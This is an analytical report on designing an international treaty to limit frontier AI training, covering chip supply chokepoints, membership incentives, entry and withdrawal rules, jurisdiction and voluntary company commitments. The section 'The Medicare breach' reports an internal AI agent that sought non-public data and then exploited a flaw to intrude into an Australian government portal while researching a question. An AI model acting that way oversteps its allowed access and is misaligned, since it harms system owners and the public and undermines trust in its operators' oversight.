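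| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Chinese firms, with older generations |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | None on the market |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany | None on the market |
| Machines that coat wafers for EUV | Tokyo Electron | Japan | Very few |

An outsider that wants to make its own frontier chips needs every step in this table, so members can stop it by withholding any step it cannot replace. The Netherlands alone, for example, could prevent a new country from building a leading-edge factory.

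The Dutch have less power over factories that already have EUV machines. ASML could refuse spare parts and servicing, but that would take time to have an effect. Drafters therefore need to know where the machines are already running. Most are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, with some in Japan and Ireland. South Korea stands out because Samsung can make both advanced processors and the memory that goes with them. If South Korea stayed outside the regime, it could supply everyone the regime was trying to restrain.

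China is a different case because it is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home, though MIRI describes China's progress as slow. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, and that it had not yet produced working chips but the government was aiming for them by 2028. If that succeeds, the Netherlands will no longer be able to hold China back, and China will be able to supply others. A regime designed to contain China would therefore work only for a limited time, which is a strong reason to make China a founding party.

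The United States, China, the Netherlands and South Korea therefore look necessary for a limit on frontier training. The inspection agreement for Taiwan's factories would have to take effect at the same time as the treaty. Germany and Japan would be valuable early members, but the treaty could start without them as long as the Netherlands joined. This list assumes that AI keeps needing large numbers of specialised chips. If that changed, the Netherlands and South Korea would matter little, and the second step of the procedure would produce a list too long to use.

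### Why willing states stay out

A state can want a treaty to succeed and still prefer to leave the burden to others. The economist Scott Barrett modeled this problem for environmental treaties in the 1990s.

Suppose there are ten identical states. Each state that joins gives up 10 units of benefit and provides all ten states, including itself, with 3 units each. With *k* members, each member has a net benefit of 3*k* − 10, while each outsider gets 3*k*. No state would join alone, because it would give up 10 units to gain 3.

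- **Three members** get 9 each and pay 10, so they are better off giving up.
- **Four members** get 12 each and pay 10, a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the other three give up as well and the leaver falls from 2 to nothing, so it stays.
- **Five members** gain 5 each. But if one leaves, the other four still have reason to continue, and the leaver collects 12 without paying. So it leaves.

The stable group has four members, who gain 2 each, while the six outsiders gain 12 each. If all ten states joined, each would gain 20. In this model, bigger benefits can shrink the stable group. If each state's joining were worth 6 to every state instead of 3, the group would have only two members, because two would already find it worthwhile to act without the rest.

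A **minimum participation rule** keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. It works only if the states willing to join would really let the treaty fail when another refuses. If the treaty starts only when all ten states are in, a state that refuses gets nothing instead of 20. But the other nine could each gain 17 by going ahead anyway, and a government that expects them to do so will hold out for the 27 it would get for free.

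Founders can also lower the cost of joining for latecomers. MIRI expects monitoring to be most expensive at the beginning, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work, and it wants the United States and China to bear most of that early cost. In the example above, a latecomer whose cost fell from 10 to below 3 would benefit from joining. Penalties for staying out also give states a reason to join, if members are willing to impose them.

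### When one outsider is enough

Barrett's model fits harms that shrink a little with every new member. Unsafe commercial AI and the spread of AI-assisted fraud are mostly of this kind. Competitive pressure on firms to cut safety spending is too, since each country that adopts the rules removes some of it.

It fits superintelligence badly, because one reckless project could be enough to cause the disaster. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Suppose five states remain outside and each has a 2% chance per year of causing the disaster. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6% a year, and about 64% over ten years. Bringing in four of the five would cut the risk to 2% a year, which is still about 18% over ten years.

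These figures are also illustrative, and the five outsiders' risks are probably not independent. If all five waited for the same breakthrough, their risks would rise and fall together and the combined risk would be lower than 9.6%. If they raced one another, each state's risk could rise above 2%. The calculation also leaves out cheating by members, which may be as dangerous as anything outsiders do.

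Releasing an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon is also a weakest-link problem, because nobody can recall the copies.

Weakest-link problems can be easier to solve than free-rider problems, because a state's effort is worth most when every other state has already made its own. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem because the disease could return from any country where it survived. Richer governments therefore paid for vaccination in poorer ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. After that, every country could stop vaccinating.

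However, no government hoped to profit from keeping smallpox, whereas one might well hope to profit from superintelligence, either because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or because it expects to control the result. MIRI worries about a state that believes it can finish before others can stop it. Such a government would see a race that everyone else had abandoned rather than a weakest-link problem. Which model applies therefore depends partly on what governments believe, and information that changes those beliefs could do more for membership than a well-drafted clause.

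### Strict treaties and large memberships

Negotiators often assume they must choose between a strict treaty with few members and a weak one with many. International texts on AI have so far fit this pattern, since the most widely endorsed ones are voluntary and no state has signed a binding limit on training.

In 2013, Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and Spilker tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 global environmental treaties. Precise obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no clear effect. Treaties that offered members assistance attracted noticeably more members. The finding on monitoring is mildly encouraging for a regime that relies on inspection, but environmental monitoring rarely involves letting foreigners into military sites or a company's most valuable buildings, and governments might object to that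 much more.

The order in which states join may also matter. In a 1998 paper, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used a formal model to argue that a small group of committed states that admits others over time will usually reach deeper cooperation than a group that includes everyone from the start. The reluctant members of a large group weaken the initial rules to what they will accept, and tightening those rules later is hard.

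Scher and colleagues outline such a sequence for AI. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then bring a full agreement into effect. Other countries could join along the way by filing the same reports.

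Starting with a few members is less risky for a free-rider problem than for a weakest-link problem. Twelve states that shared rules on unsafe products would benefit immediately, but twelve that stopped frontier training would give up their lead while everyone else continued. The choice of founders matters more in the second case, because the club must include the leading developers or be able to cut off their chip supply.

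### Rules for starting a treaty

Entry rules differ in which states must join before a treaty takes effect. The table includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty for comparison because its rule required ratification by certain named states and a set number of others.

| Agreement | What it needs to start | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five ratifications, three from Council members | No single state |
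| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Any of the 44 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | Any of the three |
| MIRI draft | In practice, the United States and China | Either |
| Middle-powers proposal | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | No single state, though India comes close |

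The Council of Europe convention's rule for entry into force is easy to satisfy. Now that the EU has joined, ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Moldova and San Marino would be enough, though none of those four has a frontier developer. That is reasonable for a convention on how governments protect rights at home, because a country that follows it benefits its own people whatever other countries do. A limit on dangerous training depends much more on what other countries do, so it would achieve little if it started with only those five parties.

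The drafters of the test ban followed almost exactly the procedure recommended at the start of this section. They listed the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, reasoning that these states could build a bomb. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed. India objected during the negotiations to being on the list. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999.

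The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty made the mistake of requiring ratification by every state that might test a nuclear weapon, including those with small programmes, which had the most to lose. They also provided no way for the treaty to enter into force if one of these states refused. The treaty has still done some good, since its monitoring stations already operate and detected North Korea's tests. But its organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

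Latin American governments avoided this problem in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region. The treaty also required every eligible state to ratify before it took effect, but it let each government waive that condition for itself. Mexico did so at once and others followed. By 1969 the treaty was in force among the states that had waived the condition, and Cuba, the last to join, ratified it in 2002. An AI treaty could name its four necessary states and let the United States and China jointly waive the requirement that the Netherlands or South Korea ratify, if either government fell or demanded too much in return for joining.

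No waiver could cover the United States or China, because the MIRI draft treaty could not operate without both. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which takes every positive decision by consensus. An inspector from each country would have to approve, in writing and on site, every training run between the treaty's monitoring threshold and the threshold above which it bans training. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to be able to attract nearly every other country. That seems plausible if both are determined, but relying on both means that a change of US president could prevent the treaty from ever taking effect.

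An entry rule that takes years to satisfy also gives developers time to train the largest models they can before the treaty takes effect. They would have a strong incentive to do so under the MIRI draft, which would leave existing models in use. Governments can reduce this risk by applying a treaty provisionally from the day they sign, as the founders of the world trade system did in 1947 under an arrangement that lasted 47 years.

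### Testing the 20% rule

The middle-powers proposal sets a threshold that the coalition can reach without a superpower but that still makes it strong enough to put pressure on one. Until the coalition reaches the threshold, its members would not have to apply penalties, which would be too weak to work and could provoke retaliation. The threshold's numbers are easy to check against real countries.

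India and the G7 countries other than the United States (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) would together pass both tests. They had about 22% of world GDP, according to the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates, and about 23% of the world's people, according to UN figures for the same year.

The population test is very hard to meet without India. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but only 9% of world population. Adding Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria would raise the population share to just under 20%, while adding India alone would raise it to 27%. India therefore has great bargaining power under the rule, although it has no leading frontier developer and controls none of the main steps in the chip chain. India also signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November, so its government might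 be reluctant to join a group set up to press Washington.

The rule also doesn't require the countries with the most direct influence on chips to join. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Germany and Taiwan together have about 11% of world GDP and less than 4% of the world's people, so a coalition of those five would fail both tests. The seven-country coalition that passes would include only Germany and Japan from that group. That coalition could restrict sales of mirrors and wafer-coating machines, but the factories that make today's AI chips already have theirs.

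GDP measures the size of the market that a coalition could close to foreign AI services, and population gives the coalition a claim to speak for more than the rich world. If the proposal's purpose is to make superpowers stop, it should include a third condition, that members include the Netherlands and at least one country where EUV machines are running. This would make the treaty harder to start, but it would also prevent it from starting in a form that the United States and China could safely ignore.

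### Leaving with the technology

A state that joins, learns from the others and then leaves may be more dangerous than one that never joined. North Korea is the standard example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party itself judges whether they have.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after international inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste. It suspended the notice after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it was resuming the old notice and had to wait only the one remaining day. Finke notes that many governments still do not accept that it left lawfully.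 The dispute made no practical difference, because North Korea kept its reactor and the fuel from which it extracted plutonium for its bombs.

Scher and colleagues want to prevent this from happening again. Their draft keeps the "extraordinary events" wording but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must either transfer control of its large chip clusters and chip-making machines to states approved by the Executive Council or destroy them under supervision. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could still act against it. The drafters acknowledge that these duties go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties.

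The requirement would be easiest to enforce against the states that matter least. A country with a few thousand imported chips might comply because members could cut off its supplies, but the United States and China could refuse. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half speed would exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, so a superpower that expelled its inspectors could break the limit long before the year was up. The requirement may also discourage the Netherlands or South Korea from joining, because leaving would mean surrendering the core of a national industry.

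Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. The two superpowers could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also place important clusters in a third country, which could seize them if their owner withdrew. Any of these would restrain a superpower better than a promise to cooperate while withdrawing. But they would also give hackers a new target, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a foreign switch inside computers that its economy relies on.

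### Four months or twelve

Finke argues for a much shorter notice period of four months. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty, until then well behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre should take 12. With a 12-month notice period, an outsider that built its data centre in four months would have eight months to train before any member was legally free to respond. A four-month period would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in another study.

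Finke's proposal assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, whereas MIRI's entire approach is meant to ensure that they can. If a regime tracked new chips and included South Korea and the Netherlands, its members would probably see a large purchase coming well before construction began, and they could block it. Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks one unless all the others consent or the parties meant to allow it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving, and Finke suggests that the prospect of an outsider overtaking the members might qualify.

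His best argument for easy exit is that governments may be more willing to accept strict rules if they know they can leave, and that a government that feels trapped may cheat instead. But in a weakest-link problem, if one state can leave quickly, the whole agreement can end quickly. If the United States gave notice, China would have to assume the worst and would probably give notice within days, and the halt would be over in four months.

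A 12-month notice period for withdrawal seems better for a halt on superintelligence, and four months for a modest limit that members could abandon without disaster. The length matters less than what a state must do before it leaves. The MIRI draft gives new parties 120 days to find their chips and gather them in declared sites. A departing party's chips would already be in those sites, so inspectors might need no longer than that to disable them. Dismantling a chip factory would take more time. A withdrawal could therefore take effect once inspectors had certified the work, with an upper limit of 12 months so that inspectors could not keep a state in the treaty by stalling.

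Finke's plan gives governments an easier way out than withdrawal. After five years, the members would have to agree on the conditions for raising the compute limit. If they failed, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted to leave would only have to wait and refuse to agree, and developers could spend the fifth year preparing for the restart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It would be safer for the limit to continue unless the members agreed to lift it.

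The treaty should also say what happens if a state whose membership was required for it to take effect later leaves. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. If China, the second-largest AI power, left and resumed work, the other parties would still have to keep their laboratories closed. By contrast, Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended the limits on battleships for all five members. Japan had given the required two years' notice in December 1934. An AI treaty could instead require an emergency meeting as soon as the United States or China gave notice. The limits would stay in place during the notice period, and the remaining members would decide before it ended whether to continue without the departing state.

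## Setting the reach over territory, people and companies

Once a treaty is in force, each party has to apply it to companies, data centres and people, many of them partly or wholly abroad. International law gives a state several grounds for regulating them.

- **Territory.** A state may regulate whatever happens on its soil, including what foreigners do there. This covers acts that start abroad and finish at home, such as a shot fired across the border.
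- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its citizens and companies wherever they are. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so an American firm's Irish subsidiary is Irish.
- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied US competition law to a cartel agreement that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad, because they meant it to affect American imports and it did.
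- **Protection of its security.** A state may punish foreigners for a few acts abroad that threaten it directly, such as forging its currency.

Governments rarely dispute the first two grounds, but they argued for decades about the third. The fourth has traditionally been narrow, and no court has applied it to AI training. A government that thought superintelligence could kill its people would have a decent argument for using the fourth ground, but so would every other government, and a laboratory could then receive contradictory orders from all of them.

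Enforcing a rule abroad is much harder than making one. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could do so, but that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore there, but it could not have sent police to arrest him in France.

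Brazil could pass a law against training runs above 10^24 FLOP anywhere in the world, but its inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas. To enforce the law against a company there, Brazil would have to wait until the company's people or money came within its reach, or ask the United States for help. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, so a country without the rule would normally have no basis for handing anyone over.

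### One training run in four countries

Suppose a company headquartered in state A trains a model in a rented data centre in state B. Its engineers are citizens of state C who moved to B for the job, and it plans to sell the model to users in state D.

| State | What it can regulate | What it can enforce without help | Gap if it is a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (headquarters) | The company's decisions worldwide | Fines, seizure of assets, prosecution of directors | The company can start again in another country |
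| B (data centre) | The chips, the power supply and everyone on site | Inspection and shutdown | Nobody can check the machines without B's consent |
| C (engineers) | Its citizens' work abroad | Prosecution when they come home | Its citizens can help the project without breaking its law |
| D (users) | Sale and use of the model | Closing its market, fines on local assets | The company keeps its customers there |

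If only B stays outside the treaty, A can still order the company to stop, and a company with most of its staff and bank accounts in A will probably obey. But A will have trouble finding out what the company is doing, because it can demand the company's records but cannot check them against the machines. A also has no authority over the local firm that owns the data centre, so that firm could rent the same chips to someone else the next day.

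If only A stays outside the regime, B can cut the power within the hour, but the company can copy the half-trained model to another country and continue there. B's membership is therefore more useful for stopping a particular run, and A's for stopping a determined developer. If both are outside, neither C nor D can stop the run. Losing D's customers might deter a commercial developer, but not one that wants the model for its own use.

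A treaty should therefore require each party to cover both the data centres on its soil and the companies that its nationals control, including foreign subsidiaries. The overlap lets one member act if another fails to. To prevent contradictory orders, the treaty could let the state with the data centre inspect first and make the stricter order prevail.

### Reaching foreign companies through the market

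The EU's AI Act takes the position of state D. Under Article 2, it applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and professional users of an AI system if people use the system's output in the EU. A Brazilian firm that uses AI to screen job applicants for a German employer comes under the Act even if the software never leaves Brazil. The Act's preamble limits this to output that the firm intended for use in the EU, so a client forwarding a document to Berlin would not by itself bring the firm under the Act.

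The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Above that level the provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may continue training. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a provider, hear its defence and fine it, so nobody can yet judge from experience whether a foreign developer would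 pay.

The Act affects how companies train models abroad in one respect. Providers need a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and the preamble applies this requirement wherever the training took place. This is still a condition of sale, so a developer can avoid it by not selling in Europe. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and kept it for internal use would be largely outside the Act. This gap is tolerable in a product safety law but would be serious in a limit on superintelligence, where disaster could come before any sale.

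The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves more to each party. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the party must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise with the United States, which had pressed for a text that left private companies out unless a state chose to include them. One party could regulate its companies by statute and another mainly by guidelines, and both might claim to comply. A treaty limiting AI training could not offer that choice, because companies do most of the training.

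### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States can claim authority over a computer even when the parent company, the data centre and the users are all foreign. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, set out to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November, which it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

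The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, "wherever located", that will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in roughly a month, so a Chinese company could exceed the MIRI draft's limit without renting enough chips to trigger the American rule.

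The United States bases its authority on where the chip or its technology came from. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre starts serving such a customer. The operator then needs American permission, even if it had no part in the original sale. Combining the chips with foreign-made equipment does not exempt them.

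Allies have resisted claims like this before. In June 1982 President Reagan barred European subsidiaries of American companies, and European firms using American technology, from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour their contracts, a Dutch court refused to apply the ban to a Dutch subsidiary, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

Washington has more leverage now, because data centres will need new chips every few years and American companies design most of them. The rule relies on that need for enforcement. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". American exporters must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. American officials therefore do not have to enter a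 data centre in Malaysia to enforce the rule, but the threat of restrictions will weaken if Huawei's chips become a good substitute.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule covers Singapore even though the country signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration within a day of the rule's release.

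The rule is a national-security measure aimed at rivals, and it would need a different test to serve as a safety rule. Under the remote-access control, a Chinese company needs a licence to rent a data centre even for harmless work, unless the work is a commercial recommender system like those online shops use. An American company can rent the same data centre for a riskier training run without a licence. A safety regime could still track chips and check customers, but base the need for permission on the size and purpose of the training run. That would also remove an incentive to move headquarters. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its head office to Singapore in 2025, and a rule based on headquarters encourages others to do the same.

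### Citizens who help abroad

The MIRI draft uses nationality to reach people as well as companies. Each party would have to stop its citizens from assisting forbidden research anywhere, including in a country that never joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires parties to extend their criminal law to citizens who break its ban abroad.

American chip controls provide some evidence that rules binding a country's own people abroad can work. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chip-making in China. Within days, several companies, including ASML, told their American staff to stop serving the affected customers. Most of those employees wanted to go home and keep working in the industry, so the United States did not need to arrest anyone. But people can change nationality. The founder of AMEC,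 a Chinese maker of chip tools, was an American citizen when the rule came out, and the company later listed him as Chinese.

Research help is harder to detect than machine servicing, because an engineer can give it over a video call. It is also harder to define, because under the MIRI draft the boundary of forbidden AI research would move as the field developed. A chemist can recognise nerve gas, but someone who reviewed an AI paper or answered a question online might not know that the work had become illegal. American courts could also treat some research help as protected speech, as an appeals court did with encryption source code in 2000. Limiting the crime to paid work and knowing assistance would leave some help legal, but prosecutors could prove the narrower crime and researchers could understand it.

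### Exemptions for defence

Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, but if a company also sells a military system to hospitals, the Act covers the hospitals' use. The Council of Europe convention has a broader exemption. It excludes national defence and also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

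Without these exemptions, many governments would probably have stayed out of the convention. But a limit on frontier training with the same exemptions would achieve little. A government could declare its largest laboratory a defence project and continue training, and its rivals would have to assume that it had done so.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers military sites but lets the host protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The host can cover equipment or turn off computer screens, but must make every reasonable effort to show inspectors that it is not breaking the treaty. At a military data centre, inspectors could count the chips and measure power use without seeing what the software was for. That would be enough for a small cluster, but at a large one they would also need to establish that the chips were running finished models and not training a new one. A military would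 find that far more intrusive. Negotiators could instead cap the size of military clusters, although armed forces that expect to depend on AI would resist.

### The Medicare breach

An AI system can do damage in another country without anyone going there. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent had been looking up government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health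 agency, then found a flaw in the Medicare portal. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Albanese then disclosed it publicly, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

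Australia has a strong claim to jurisdiction because the agent intruded into an Australian government system, and Australian computer-crime law covers acts abroad that have results in Australia. Fault is harder to establish, because the offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says it did not intend what happened. Prosecutors would have to find fault in the company's own conduct, perhaps in running an agent with weaker safeguards on the open internet. The government was still considering whether anyone had broken the law when OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

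Australia also depended on OpenAI for information about the breach. At the hearing, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon had flown in from the United States, where an Australian committee could not have compelled him to testify. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

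A law modelled on the AI Act would not have fitted this case well, because OpenAI was using the agent internally. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A reporting law could bind OpenAI, which does business in Australia, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign laboratory with no customers or assets there. Only the laboratory's home state could reliably make it report. A treaty should therefore oblige each party to make its developers notify any affected government within days of suspecting a breach. Members could easily extend this duty to cover victims in non-member countries, and they would learn about dangerous agents sooner.

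### Asking companies to promise

Governments have also asked companies directly for promises, since companies run the agents and the training. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Each promised to set its own threshold for when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The companies were to publish their plans before the Paris summit in February 2025. Several missed the deadline and faced no penalty, because the commitments contain none.

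The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has a narrower membership. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the signatories as President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as happened in Australia. But none of the four measures requires a company to tell the victim of a hack or includes the promise made in Seoul to stop if the risks are too high.

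The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also lets companies choose their own auditors and sets no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

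Breaking these promises could still have legal consequences at home. American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. A company that announced an audit and never held one would therefore risk legal action, but one that held a weak audit or openly withdrew from the accord would probably be safe. Neither text gives other countries a right to complain.

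The law of the sea offers a stronger way to bind companies. A company sponsored by a member state can sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, to mine the international seabed. The authority can fine the company or cancel the contract, and a special chamber hears disputes. An AI inspectorate could use similar contracts for large training runs. The developer would accept inspections and penalties directly, and its home state would promise to enforce them.

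Seabed mining has also exposed the weakness of such contracts. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold contracts with the authority, asked the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine. An AI developer could likewise turn to a friendly non-member, but it would also need chips. The contract should therefore let the inspectorate notify chip suppliers of a breach, and members should require those suppliers to stop supplying the developer wherever it moves.

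## Whether the rules bind states that have not joined

When The Metals Company asked the American government for permission to mine the seabed, Leticia Carvalho, head of the International Seabed Authority, said that no state may mine there outside the authority's rules, even if it never joined the law of the sea convention. The American government considers every country free to mine the seabed. The same dispute would arise over an AI treaty as soon as a company in a non-member country trained a model that the treaty bans.

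Suppose the MIRI draft came into force between the United States, China and sixty other states, but Saudi Arabia did not join. A company in Riyadh then trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. If the members claimed that the Saudi government had broken international law by allowing the training run, they would have to show either that Saudi Arabia had accepted the limit or that some law outside the treaty forbade the run.

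### Consent, and lighter ways of giving it

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not joined it, unless that state consents. The rule is older than the convention. In the 1920s France tried to abolish customs-free zones along its border with Switzerland and relied on the Treaty of Versailles, which Switzerland had not signed. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1932 that the treaty bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

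Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates a duty for a third state, meaning one that has not joined the treaty, only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the duty in writing. Rights are easier to give, because under Article 36 the law presumes that a third state agrees to a right until it indicates otherwise.

The third-state rule also limits what members can authorise one another to do. The MIRI draft does not oblige members to enforce its ban against non-members, but according to MIRI they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. That clause governs relations between members. It cannot remove any legal protection that Saudi Arabia already has, so a measure that was unlawful before the treaty remains unlawful.

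Under Article 35, Saudi Arabia could accept the compute limit in a letter without joining a body that Washington and Beijing control. Drafters of AI agreements have hardly used this option. Under Article 37, neither side could then cancel or change that duty alone unless they had agreed otherwise. Saudi Arabia would therefore find it harder to withdraw than a party to the MIRI draft, which can leave with 12 months' notice. And when the treaty's technical body lowered the limit for members, the lower limit would not apply to Saudi Arabia without its consent. To avoid both problems, a standard letter should accept future changes in advance and include the same exit terms that members have.

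A government can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the officials had meant to commit the country. A Saudi minister might create a duty by telling the UN General Assembly that the kingdom would keep to the limit, but not by saying that it hoped to.

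### How a treaty rule becomes custom

Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to become binding on states that have not joined, as customary international law. The International Law Commission, a UN expert body that codifies international law, explained in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) that a general practice creates such a rule only if states also believe the law requires the practice (*opinio juris*). A country that caps training to save electricity therefore does not help establish a customary rule against large training runs.

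The leading authority on how treaty rules become customary law is the International Court of Justice's judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf cases* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, with each boundary equally far from the two nearest coasts. Germany's coast curves inwards between them, so the two boundaries would have met offshore and left Germany with a small wedge. Article 6 of a 1958 convention supported equidistance where neighbours could not agree and no special circumstances applied, but Germany had signed the convention without ratifying it.

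The Court ruled for Germany by 11 votes to 6. It first rejected the argument that Germany had accepted Article 6 by its conduct. A state that could have ratified a treaty but did not becomes bound by it through conduct only if that conduct is very definite and very consistent.

It then asked whether Article 6 had become custom, and set conditions that lawyers still use:

- The provision must be of a kind that could serve as a general rule of law. Article 6 was a poor candidate, because it applied only if negotiation failed and states could opt out of it when they joined.
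- Participation must be widespread and representative, and must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects.
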